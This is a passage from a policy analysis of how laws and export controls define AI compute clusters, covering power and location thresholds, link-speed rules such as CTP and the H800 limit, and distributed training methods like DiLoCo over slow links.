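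Epoch AI's separate catalogue of datacenters has a looser rule on location. Buildings belong to one datacenter if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), run AI hardware and have the same hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network joins them. Two such buildings 8 km apart would be one datacenter in this catalogue, but probably two clusters in the cluster list.

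Even a firm 10 km limit would leave some cases open. If three halls stand in a row, each 8 km from the next, the two at the ends are 16 km apart. A rule would have to specify whether the middle hall joins them into one cluster, much as the executive order does for cables with the word "transitively". Researchers can decide this case by case, but a company facing penalties needs to know the answer before it builds.

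### Power limits

Some US texts measure a site by its electrical power. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, including both training and running models. Projects that meet this definition can qualify for faster permits and financial support.

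Developers want to meet this definition, so they have no reason to split a site. They may instead be tempted to present several small buildings as one "facility", a word the order does not define. The order also lists other ways to qualify, such as $500 million in committed spending, but these do not help a smaller datacenter, because a Data Center Project must exceed 100 megawatts.

Power is easier to check from outside than the number of chips, but it is only a rough guide to computing speed. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents for each megawatt its computing equipment draws, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle has about 790.

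Where the regulator measures power also matters. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20–50% to the power that computing equipment uses. A site with 80 megawatts of computers would need 96 to 120 megawatts in total, and whether it exceeds the limit could depend on whether its cooling counts as load "dedicated to" AI.

As chips become more efficient, a power limit also allows more computing, whereas a cluster can reach a limit in operations per second using less power.

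The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) combines power with location, ownership and use. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026 to halt the construction and upgrading of AI datacenters until Congress passes safeguards. Buildings and equipment are an AI datacenter if they meet three conditions:

- They stand on one site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites".
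- The same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them.
- They develop or run AI models "at scale", or they exceed 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack.

The ownership condition adds up the holdings of related companies, which the 2023 order had no way of doing. The alternative based on power lets an inspector identify a datacenter from its equipment, without knowing what software it runs. An owner could get around that part by using older chips with air cooling and putting only one server in each rack, since an eight-chip H100 server needs about 10 kilowatts at most. But the bill would still cover the owner for developing or running models at scale, because that condition has no minimum in megawatts.

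The bill does not define "at scale" or "otherwise connected". A court might take "connected" to mean physically joined, for instance by a private road or a shared substation, because the word follows "contiguous" and "adjacent". A broader reading would include any two sites joined by fibre.

Rahman wrote in May 2026 that every cluster-reporting threshold so far had measured size by computing speed alone. The Senate bill is a partial exception, since it would also require quarterly federal reports on each datacenter it covers. The Associated Press, in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

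### Four installations under each definition

The table applies these definitions to 120,000 H100s in four arrangements. In each case, one company owns all the chips, has just installed them and uses them to train a single model. Links within and between halls run at 400 Gbit/s, and capacity figures are for 16-bit precision. At 1 to 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, all 120,000 chips draw 120 to 144 megawatts, and a hall of 60,000 draws 60 to 72 megawatts.

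"One" means that all the chips count as a single unit, "two" that each hall counts separately, and "none" that the definition covers nothing.

| Definition | One hall of 120,000 | Two halls of 60,000 on one campus | The same halls 1,000 km apart | 7,500 nodes of 16 on home broadband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | One | Unclear: one or none | None | None |
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | One | One | Unclear: one or none | None |
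| SB 1047, 2024 | One | One | Unclear: one or none | None |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | One | One | One | One |
| Epoch AI, GPU clusters | One | One | Two | None |
| Epoch AI, datacenters | One | One | Two | None, unless the homes are close together |
| Permit order, 2025 | One | Unclear: one or none | None | None |
| Senate moratorium bill, 2026 | One | One | Unclear: one or two | Unclear: one or none |

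Whether the two halls on one campus count together depends on the meaning of "datacenter" in the 2023 order and "facility" in the permit order. When the halls are 1,000 km apart, the Commerce Department proposal and SB 1047 cover them only if the cable between them is "data center networking". The Senate bill covers both halls either way, but it counts them as a single datacenter only if the cable makes them "connected sites".

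Counting 8-bit operations would bring a hall of 60,000 chips to 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, enough to make it a cluster by itself under the order, the Commerce Department proposal and SB 1047. Every "none" for the separated halls in those three rows would then become "two".

Under the MIRI draft, the home nodes are a single cluster because they work together, even though each is exactly at the limit of 16 and would be exempt on its own. The authorities would have to prove the connection between the nodes. Under the Senate bill, the same nodes might count as one datacenter if an internet connection is enough to make 7,500 homes "connected sites", though its drafters probably didn't intend that.

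## What happened when export controls measured connection speed?

The 2023 executive order, SB 1047 and MIRI's draft are all based on the assumption that link speed helps to identify a powerful cluster. US export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before shipping certain goods abroad, relied on it twice. From 1991 to 2006, a formula for rating large computers took account of the speed of their internal links, and from 2022 to 2023, a rule on AI chips set a limit on link speed. The 2022 rule also contained a location test, which defined a supercomputer by the space it takes up.

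### How the formula worked

The United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to countries that might use them to design weapons or break codes. To decide which sales needed a licence, they gave each machine a single score, its Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out the method. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, included the same method in its December 1998 list.

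The calculation starts with a rating for each processor, which is lower for processors that handle shorter numbers. It then adds the ratings together, starting with the fastest processor:

CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + … + Cn × TPn

TP is a processor's rating and C is its weight. The fastest processor counts in full. If the processors share one memory, each of the others has a weight of 0.75. If they have separate memories and exchange data over channels, the weight depends on how many processors there are and how fast the channels are:

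| Processor's place in the order | Weight |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 × k |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| 257th and later | 0.30 × k |

The factor for link speed is k = min(S/20, 1), where S is the combined speed, in megabytes per second (MB/s), of all the channels connected to the processor. At 10 MB/s, k is 0.5, and at 20 MB/s or more, it is 1. The 2nd to 12th processors are exempt from this discount if they are rated above 50 Mtops.

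Take a machine with 256 processors, each rated at 100 Mtops and connected at 10 MB/s. Its score is

100 + (11 × 75) + (20 × 37.5) + (32 × 30) + (192 × 22.5) = 6,955 Mtops.

From January 1996, a US company could sell without a licence a computer of up to 7,000 Mtops to a civilian buyer in China or Russia, so this machine would have been just within the limit. The same processors with faster links would have been well over it.

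| How the 256 processors are connected | CTP in Mtops |
|---|---|
| Shared memory | 19,225 |
| Special channels, 20 MB/s or faster | 12,985 |
| Special channels, 10 MB/s | 6,955 |
| Local office network | 100 |

The last row follows from a note that excluded processors joined by local networks, wide area networks or any connection "implemented by software". Exporters did not add these processors' ratings together, so a cluster of ordinary computers was rated no higher than one of its computers.

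The discount for slow links also lost much of its effect as links improved. Its threshold was 20 MB/s in both the 1998 and 2001 lists. A separate limit, on equipment for connecting computers, was 80 MB/s in the Wassenaar Arrangement's 1998 list and 1,250 MB/s in the US list of 2001, so regulators evidently knew that links were getting faster, but they did not change the formula. The 20 MB/s threshold equals 160 Mbit/s, about half the average download speed of a US home today.

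### Clusters of ordinary computers

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study at Stanford University to find out which computers the government could still control. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) concluded that it could control those above 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Below that level, they argued, too many machines were sold through too many dealers to track. They expected the level to rise to about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and above 16,000 before the end of the decade.

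They had little doubt that most clusters of workstations, the powerful desktop computers of the time, were uncontrollable. A buyer could assemble one from ordinary machines and standard network equipment, and download the coordinating software for free. But they advised against basing the limit on what clusters could do, because the links in a cluster were 10 to 100 times worse than those in a purpose-built machine.

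Clusters gave excellent results on problems that divide into independent parts, such as some kinds of image analysis, but were not competitive at weather prediction, in which processors must exchange data constantly. Goodman and colleagues concluded that a single score like CTP was a poor way to classify networked systems. AI training presents the same difficulty, because the link speed a developer needs depends on how often the chips exchange results.

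GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, was not convinced by the study. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) pointed out that the Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence that machines below the team's limit were uncontrollable. GAO also asked government agencies whether any country of concern had upgraded an exported computer beyond the legal limit, and they had no evidence that any had. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) found that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

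Two years later the evidence on clusters was stronger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from freely available parts, while the limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia was 28,000. It included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a country subject to the same limit. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

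These clusters had drawbacks that their scores did not reflect. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, its owner had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. The 70,000 Mtops figure was also a theoretical maximum, so it is a poor guide to how a cluster would have performed on a weapons problem.

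An advisory committee to the Commerce Department looked for a better measure and considered counting processors, measuring power and using a standard test program. GAO found that none of these would address clusters. A government could count the processors in each machine it licensed without learning how many machines the buyer would later connect.

The government kept raising the limit. The threshold for a "supercomputer" was 195 Mtops until the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised it, and by January 2002 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 Mtops. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the government justified the last increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell machines of about that speed, but only one of them did so by May.

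Officials still disagreed about clusters. The State Department told GAO that buyers could link computers to get around the controls, but an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. Both positions are plausible if they refer to different tasks.

### Why the formula changed in 2006

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the previous December. Unlike CTP, APP does not include link speed. To calculate it, each processor's speed on 64-bit numbers is multiplied by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 if it is not. The results are then added up and given in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. The new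 licensing limit was 0.75 WT.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives several reasons for the change. CTP rated clusters of cheap processors too highly compared with vector supercomputers, which had more military value. It counted operations on short numbers, which overstated ordinary processors' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. It was also hard to calculate.

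BIS had received proposals to give link speed or memory a larger role, but it found that all the alternatives suggested since 1999 were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), some CTP calculations required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts had difficulty agreeing on the result. Exporters could usually calculate APP from published specifications.

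The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still considered links to some extent under APP, which kept the old exemption for ordinary networks. According to the BIS guide, machines joined by common industry networks, including Ethernet and InfiniBand, don't count together, but machines joined by certain manufacturers' own high-performance networks do.

The guide's examples show how much this matters. One processor core from the chip maker AMD, running at 2.6 billion cycles per second with two operations per cycle, scores

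2.6 × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00156 WT.

A Cray supercomputer with 4,096 such processors on Cray's own network scores 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. A cluster of 1,024 four-core servers joined by Ethernet scores 0.00624 WT, the same as one server. The two systems have equal processing power, but the Cray's score is 1,024 times the cluster's.

AI datacenters now mostly use InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers, so under the guide's interpretation, a hall with 100,000 AI chips would count as a single server. Any rule that relies on an undefined phrase such as "data center networking" risks a similar result, because an official may interpret the phrase by the type of equipment and ignore its speed.

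The exemption made more sense for exports than it would for reporting. When a company ships ordinary servers, there is no cluster yet, and the foreign buyer can connect them later without telling anyone in the United States. A reporting rule applies to an owner whose machines are already connected, and the regulator can require that owner to describe the links. The export rules missed clusters largely because they applied at the point of sale, so this failure is weak evidence against counting connected machines in a register. However, CTP's fixed link speed and single score for every task would cause the same problems in a register.

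### The 600 GB/s limit on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its score (speed times number of bits, as in MIRI's draft) was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), both directions combined. Links to ordinary memory did not count. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s, and so did the faster H100.

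Falling short of one condition was enough to escape the rule, as it was with the executive order a year later. By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its main links cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023 and was an H100 with its main links cut from 900 GB/s to 400. An ordinary connection to the rest of the server added 128 GB/s, so the H800's total was 528 GB/s, which was under the limit. The H800 matched the H100's speed at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used in AI training.

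The best-known model trained on H800s is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Its developer, DeepSeek, reported using 2,048 of them for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 = 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run cost $5.6 million, not including earlier experiments. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company then used 512 H800s to train its reasoning model R1 on top of V3, at a reported cost of $294,000. In 2025, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, used H800s to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

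DeepSeek had to work around the slower links. It avoided a common way of dividing a model, which requires constant communication within a server, and it limited each token to parts of the model on at most four servers. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15%) to move data. DeepSeek would have had to set aside some units on H100s too, so the slower links account for only some of the 20.

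The run's 3.3 × 10^24 operations were roughly a third of what the chips could have done in that time at their rated 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic at 8 bits, which doubles the rated speed, so a sixth is a fairer figure. That is well below the 40% typical of large runs, but DeepSeek did not repeat the training on H100s, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from the links.

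BIS dropped the limit on link speed in October 2023. Any chip with a score of 4,800 or more then needed a licence, however slow its links were. This covered the A800 and H800. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, a chip with a score of 1,700 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.8 and needs a licence, even though it takes three of them to exceed 4,800. A lower tier of the rule covered some weaker chips.

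Nvidia then slowed the arithmetic instead. Its next chip for China, the H20, had the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s but a score of 2,368, just under the lower tier's threshold of 2,400.

| Chip | Score | Main links, GB/s | Licence under the 2022 rule | Licence under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
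| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Link speed was again part of the controls, but a chip could no longer avoid them just by having slower links.

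An owner who wanted to avoid a reporting rule could copy Nvidia and choose links just below the limit, but would have less reason to. Nvidia could sell the same modified design to many customers, and only their training ran slower. An owner who slows down its own cluster makes all its own training runs slower, and avoids only paperwork if the rule requires just a report. Owners would have a much stronger incentive to do this under a treaty that bans large training runs.

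The H800 also provides little evidence about the speeds that reporting rules use. Its limit applied to links between chips inside a server, and 600 GB/s in both directions together is 2,400 Gbit/s each way. The links between DeepSeek's servers provided 400 Gbit/s per chip, more than the executive order, SB 1047 or the 2024 proposal required. The cluster would have fallen outside those definitions only because of its size, about 2% of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. DeepSeek showed that a developer can train a strong model with somewhat slower links inside each server, but this doesn't show that a developer could train one over slow links between cities.

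### A supercomputer in 41,600 cubic feet

The October 2022 rule also restricted sales of chips and other equipment for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". That is about 1,180 cubic metres. A note to the definition explains the figure as 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high:

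400 × 4 × 4 × 6.5 = 41,600 cubic feet.

The envelope can include empty floor space between racks and extend over adjacent floors. BIS left the definition unchanged when it rewrote the chip rule in October 2023, and no later rule appears to have removed it.

The definition has no minimum link speed, but it sets a size for "the same place". The executive order set none for "a single datacenter". An inspector could therefore check the definition with a floor plan and a list of chips. An H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. With four eight-chip servers in each rack, they fill 47 racks, which take up less than an eighth of the permitted volume.

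A normal installation fits easily within the volume limit, so the condition matters mainly to someone who wants to avoid it. At rack height, the envelope covers 6,400 square feet of floor. If an owner spreads 2,000 H100s evenly over twice that area, each half holds 1,000 chips with 67 petaflops, and on a strict reading the hall contains no supercomputer. The cables need to be only a few metres longer. Two separate buildings with 1,000 chips each would also fall outside the definition, whatever the speed of the link between them. The executive order's location condition is harder to avoid inside a building, because all the machines in one datacenter count, however far apart they are.

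The rule's number formats are another weakness if the aim is to find AI clusters. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but AI training mostly uses shorter ones. Nvidia had reduced the H800's 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations per second, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips totaled about 2 petaflops at 64 bits. At 32 bits they reached 137 petaflops, also below the limit. They would exceed it only if 32-bit arithmetic includes a faster Nvidia format that shortens 32-bit numbers to 19 bits. So a cluster that trained one of the leading models of 2024 may not have counted as a supercomputer under a rule written two years earlier.

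Enforcement would be easier in a reporting rule, because the owner of a cluster knows where every rack stands. An exporter needs a licence under the supercomputer provision if it knows, or has good reason to believe, that its goods are going to such a machine, but it may never see the building. The owner also decides where to put the racks, however, so a regulator who used the volume test would also need a rule against spacing them out to avoid the test.

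## Can chips at separate sites train one model?

Large developers already train single models across several datacenters, and smaller groups have done it over the public internet. How much this undermines a definition depends on the speed of the links between sites. Datacenters joined by fibre far faster than 100 Gbit/s fall outside the 2023 executive order's definition only because they fail its location condition. Sites with slow links between them also fail its speed condition.

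### Datacenters with fast fibre between them

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, Epoch AI, 2025) describes a design that spreads datacenters across 23 sites to get enough electricity. Developers may want 10-gigawatt clusters by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can supply. Each datacenter would be near a gas plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together, the datacenters would hold about 51,000 racks with 3.7 million GPUs.

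The sites would train in the ordinary way, averaging their gradients after every step. The design works only if this exchange takes little time compared with the step itself:

- **Length of a step:** Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. Processing 1.1 billion tokens per step takes 1.8 million steps, so each can last 4.8 seconds in a 100-day run.
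- **Travel time:** a signal needs 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km of fibre.
- **Sending time:** at 16 bits per parameter, the gradient comes to 1.15 million Gbit. Links of 6 million Gbit/s carry it in about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, which adds less than 5% to each step, or at most five days to the run. Part of the exchange can happen while the chips are still computing.

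These links would be 60,000 times as fast as the order required, but would add only about 0.2% to the total cost. Epoch AI estimated $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks.

The least certain number is the 1.1 billion tokens per step, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. If training needed fewer tokens per step, the sites would have to exchange gradients more often and the delay would grow. An owner of separate sites would also need permits in many states and have more equipment that could fail. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get the power, and to spread out mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

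The executive order would have covered all 23 sites, because even the smallest exceeds 10^20 operations per second by itself. The government would have learned of 23 clusters, but not that they worked as one. Sites under the limit would not have had to report at all. Counting 16-bit operations, a site with 555 of these racks stays just under the limit and draws about 109 megawatts, so 92 such sites could hold the same 10 gigawatts of hardware without reporting any of it. Epoch AI did not estimate the cost of that version, but it did remark that very small datacenters offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them".

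### What companies do across sites

Google has trained several generations of its models across separate sites, including the first Gemini and Gemini 2.5. It trained Gemini 2.5 in several buildings, and Epoch AI thinks there were probably two to four, close together. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the hardware implies a combined 1.6 × 10^19 to 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, so the buildings together may have fallen below the order's computing threshold even without its location condition.

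SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away. It reports that Google is adding high-bandwidth fibre in the region. In a May 2025 test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI.

Microsoft is planning a network of large AI datacenters in different regions that can train together. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. That is about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for its whole hypothetical network. Microsoft's fibre may carry much more than training traffic, but Epoch AI's figure may be too low. Even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost of the hypothetical buildings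 and racks.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much speed they lose. Transformer infers from the race to build giant datacenters that the loss is substantial. But one would expect the same race if the loss were small, because a single campus is simpler to run.

Limited power gives owners a reason to spread chips across sites, apart from any wish to avoid reporting. According to Epoch AI, US power companies take over 55 months to process a request for more than 200 megawatts and would rather sign several smaller contracts. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* makes a similar case for Europe, where individual clusters are too small for frontier training. It finds that combining them would relieve the power shortage but would not add chips. A location condition would miss some of these arrangements even if every owner were trying to comply.

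### How DiLoCo works over slow links

Ordinary training needs an exchange after every step. Distributed Low-Communication training, or DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, lets each node work alone for many steps first. One round goes as follows:

1. Every node starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data. These are the local or "inner" steps.
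3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The nodes then average these differences.
4. An "outer" update uses the average to change the starting model, and every node receives the result as its new copy.

For M nodes, with θ standing for the parameters, the averaged change is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ_start − θ_1) + … + (θ_start − θ_M)].

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08 (from 0.10 and 0.06), and subtracting that from the starting value would give 0.92. DiLoCo usually adds momentum, a fading total of the changes from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the parameter, momentum pushes it further down.

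Momentum makes a noticeable difference. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 512-million-parameter model had a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 2.76 when trained with momentum and 2.87 without it.

DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, because the nodes exchange one set of differences instead of H gradients. However, their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, because each node computes its corrections without the others' updates. Each node must also hold a complete copy of the model, so its memory limits the model's size unless several nodes split a copy between them, which requires much more frequent communication.

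### Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo method, nodes send nothing for a long time and then send everything at once while their chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced three changes. Nodes exchange fragments of the model at different times, which lowers the peak network speed they need. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a few steps later. They also send their updates using fewer bits per number.

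Training during the transfer seems to depend on splitting the model into fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that overlapped training with the transfer but didn't split the model. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Overlap without splitting also saved little time on slow links, because it works for only about five steps and a whole model takes much longer to send.

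In Streaming DiLoCo, every node still waits for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes that wait. A central program collects fragments from whichever nodes are ready, allows a short grace period for others, and gives more weight to nodes that have processed more data. It then sends the updated fragment to every node. A node that breaks down misses some rounds and later copies the current model from another node.

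Separate sites benefit from decoupled training because any of them may lose power or its connection. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Eight independent nodes spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could drop its failed chips. Model quality hardly changed. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests after decoupled training without failures and 70.1% after ordinary training. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 nodes than with eight.

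*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight nodes across the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. With the model split into 24 fragments, a node sends roughly 1 GB at each step, which takes 1.6 to 4 seconds at those speeds. The transfers fitted within the computing time, and the run was about as fast as the same method in a single datacenter.

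Douillard also reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", and it is a poor guide to what a company would do, because a company planning conventional training would lease more fibre. The match with a single datacenter is more useful, because it means eight distant sites lost almost no speed on links far below 100 Gbit/s.

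### How much bandwidth a 72-billion-parameter model needs

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 GB, or 1,152 Gbit. The table shows the average speed at which a node must send its results if each training step lasts 10 seconds.

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 144 GB | 10 seconds | 115 Gbit/s |
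| Exchange after 100 steps | 144 GB | 1,000 seconds | 1.15 Gbit/s |
| The same, with compression | 2 GB | 1,000 seconds | 16 Mbit/s |

The compression comes from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, who give its ratio as more than 146. Dividing 1.15 Gbit/s by 146 would give 8 Mbit/s, half the figure in the table. The difference lies in the number format. Their method divides the model into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. A change needs 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block takes

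64 × 14 = 896 bits.

Uncompressed, the block would take 131,072 bits in a 32-bit format, 146 times its compressed size. In the 16-bit format used here, it would take 65,536 bits, 73 times its compressed size.

In the system that Lidin and colleagues used, every node also downloads the updates of all the others. With 20 nodes, each one downloads at 19 × 16, or about 300 Mbit/s, just below the average US home download speed. The 16 Mbit/s upload is less than a third of the average US home upload speed. All these figures assume that the transfer is spread over the whole interval. If the nodes stop training while they exchange updates, they need faster links or lose training time.

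Only the first row of the table is above the executive order's threshold of 100 Gbit/s. The second row is already far below the 25 Gbit/s threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, so none of the speed thresholds in these definitions would cover it.

Larger models need faster links. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and steps of 26 seconds. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed links of 324 Gbit/s. Exchanging updates every 100 steps reduced this to 34 Gbit/s, and every 300 steps to 13 Gbit/s. The simulation did not include strong compression, which would lower these figures further.

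It seems surprising that a node can discard more than 98% of its changes. It actually only postpones them: whatever it does not send, it keeps and adds to the next round's changes, slightly reduced. Small changes that keep pointing the same way eventually become large enough to send. Sarfi and colleagues, who developed the method under the name SparseLoCo, tested it on their 512-million-parameter model with eight nodes:

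| Method | Loss | Data per exchange | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.1% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of values | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 |

Sending 3.1% of the values cut total traffic almost 900-fold and barely reduced quality. The 1.6% used for Covenant-72B falls between the last two rows. Keeping the unsent remainder probably also explains why 2 bits per value are enough. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues shortened values to 2 bits without that correction, the loss rose by 32%, but with 4 bits it rose by only 0.09%.

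### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system paid participants for useful work. A checking program tested whether their updates improved the model and chose up to 20 updates for each round. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 per round.

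Each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s. Each was therefore slightly above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, though 20 participants together had well under 1% of the capacity specified in the executive order.

The participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results. They were computing for

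1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 70) = 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues state that participants' connections were limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These speeds are too slow for the 70-second pauses. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbit/s takes over two minutes, and downloading 19 such updates at 500 Mbit/s takes about ten. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. The download limit would then be about 4 Gbit/s, which is common enough for a business but well beyond an ordinary home connection. If the limits are correct as printed, the pauses should have been much longer, and the share of time spent computing closer to 60 or 65%.

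The finished model, Covenant-72B, is comparable to Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much data. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The two models learned from different data, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of slow links. They do show that a model of this size can reach comparable results when its nodes communicate only every 20 minutes.

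Rahman estimates that training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and in May 2026 still considered it the largest published DiLoCo-type run. It took about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024 that also used DiLoCo. But xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI made its 23-site design, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,000 times as many. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's.

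Epoch AI found a similar gap for earlier models trained over the internet. The gap is not strong evidence that the method stops working at larger scales. Covenant-72B was trained on about 160 chips at a time, and companies that own hundreds of thousands of chips can afford fast fibre, so they have had little reason to try training over the internet.

### How well the method scales

In the most systematic test, Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, exchanging updates every 30 steps, and compared the loss with that of ordinary training on the same amount of data. A plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

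| Parameters | Two nodes | Four nodes | Eight nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

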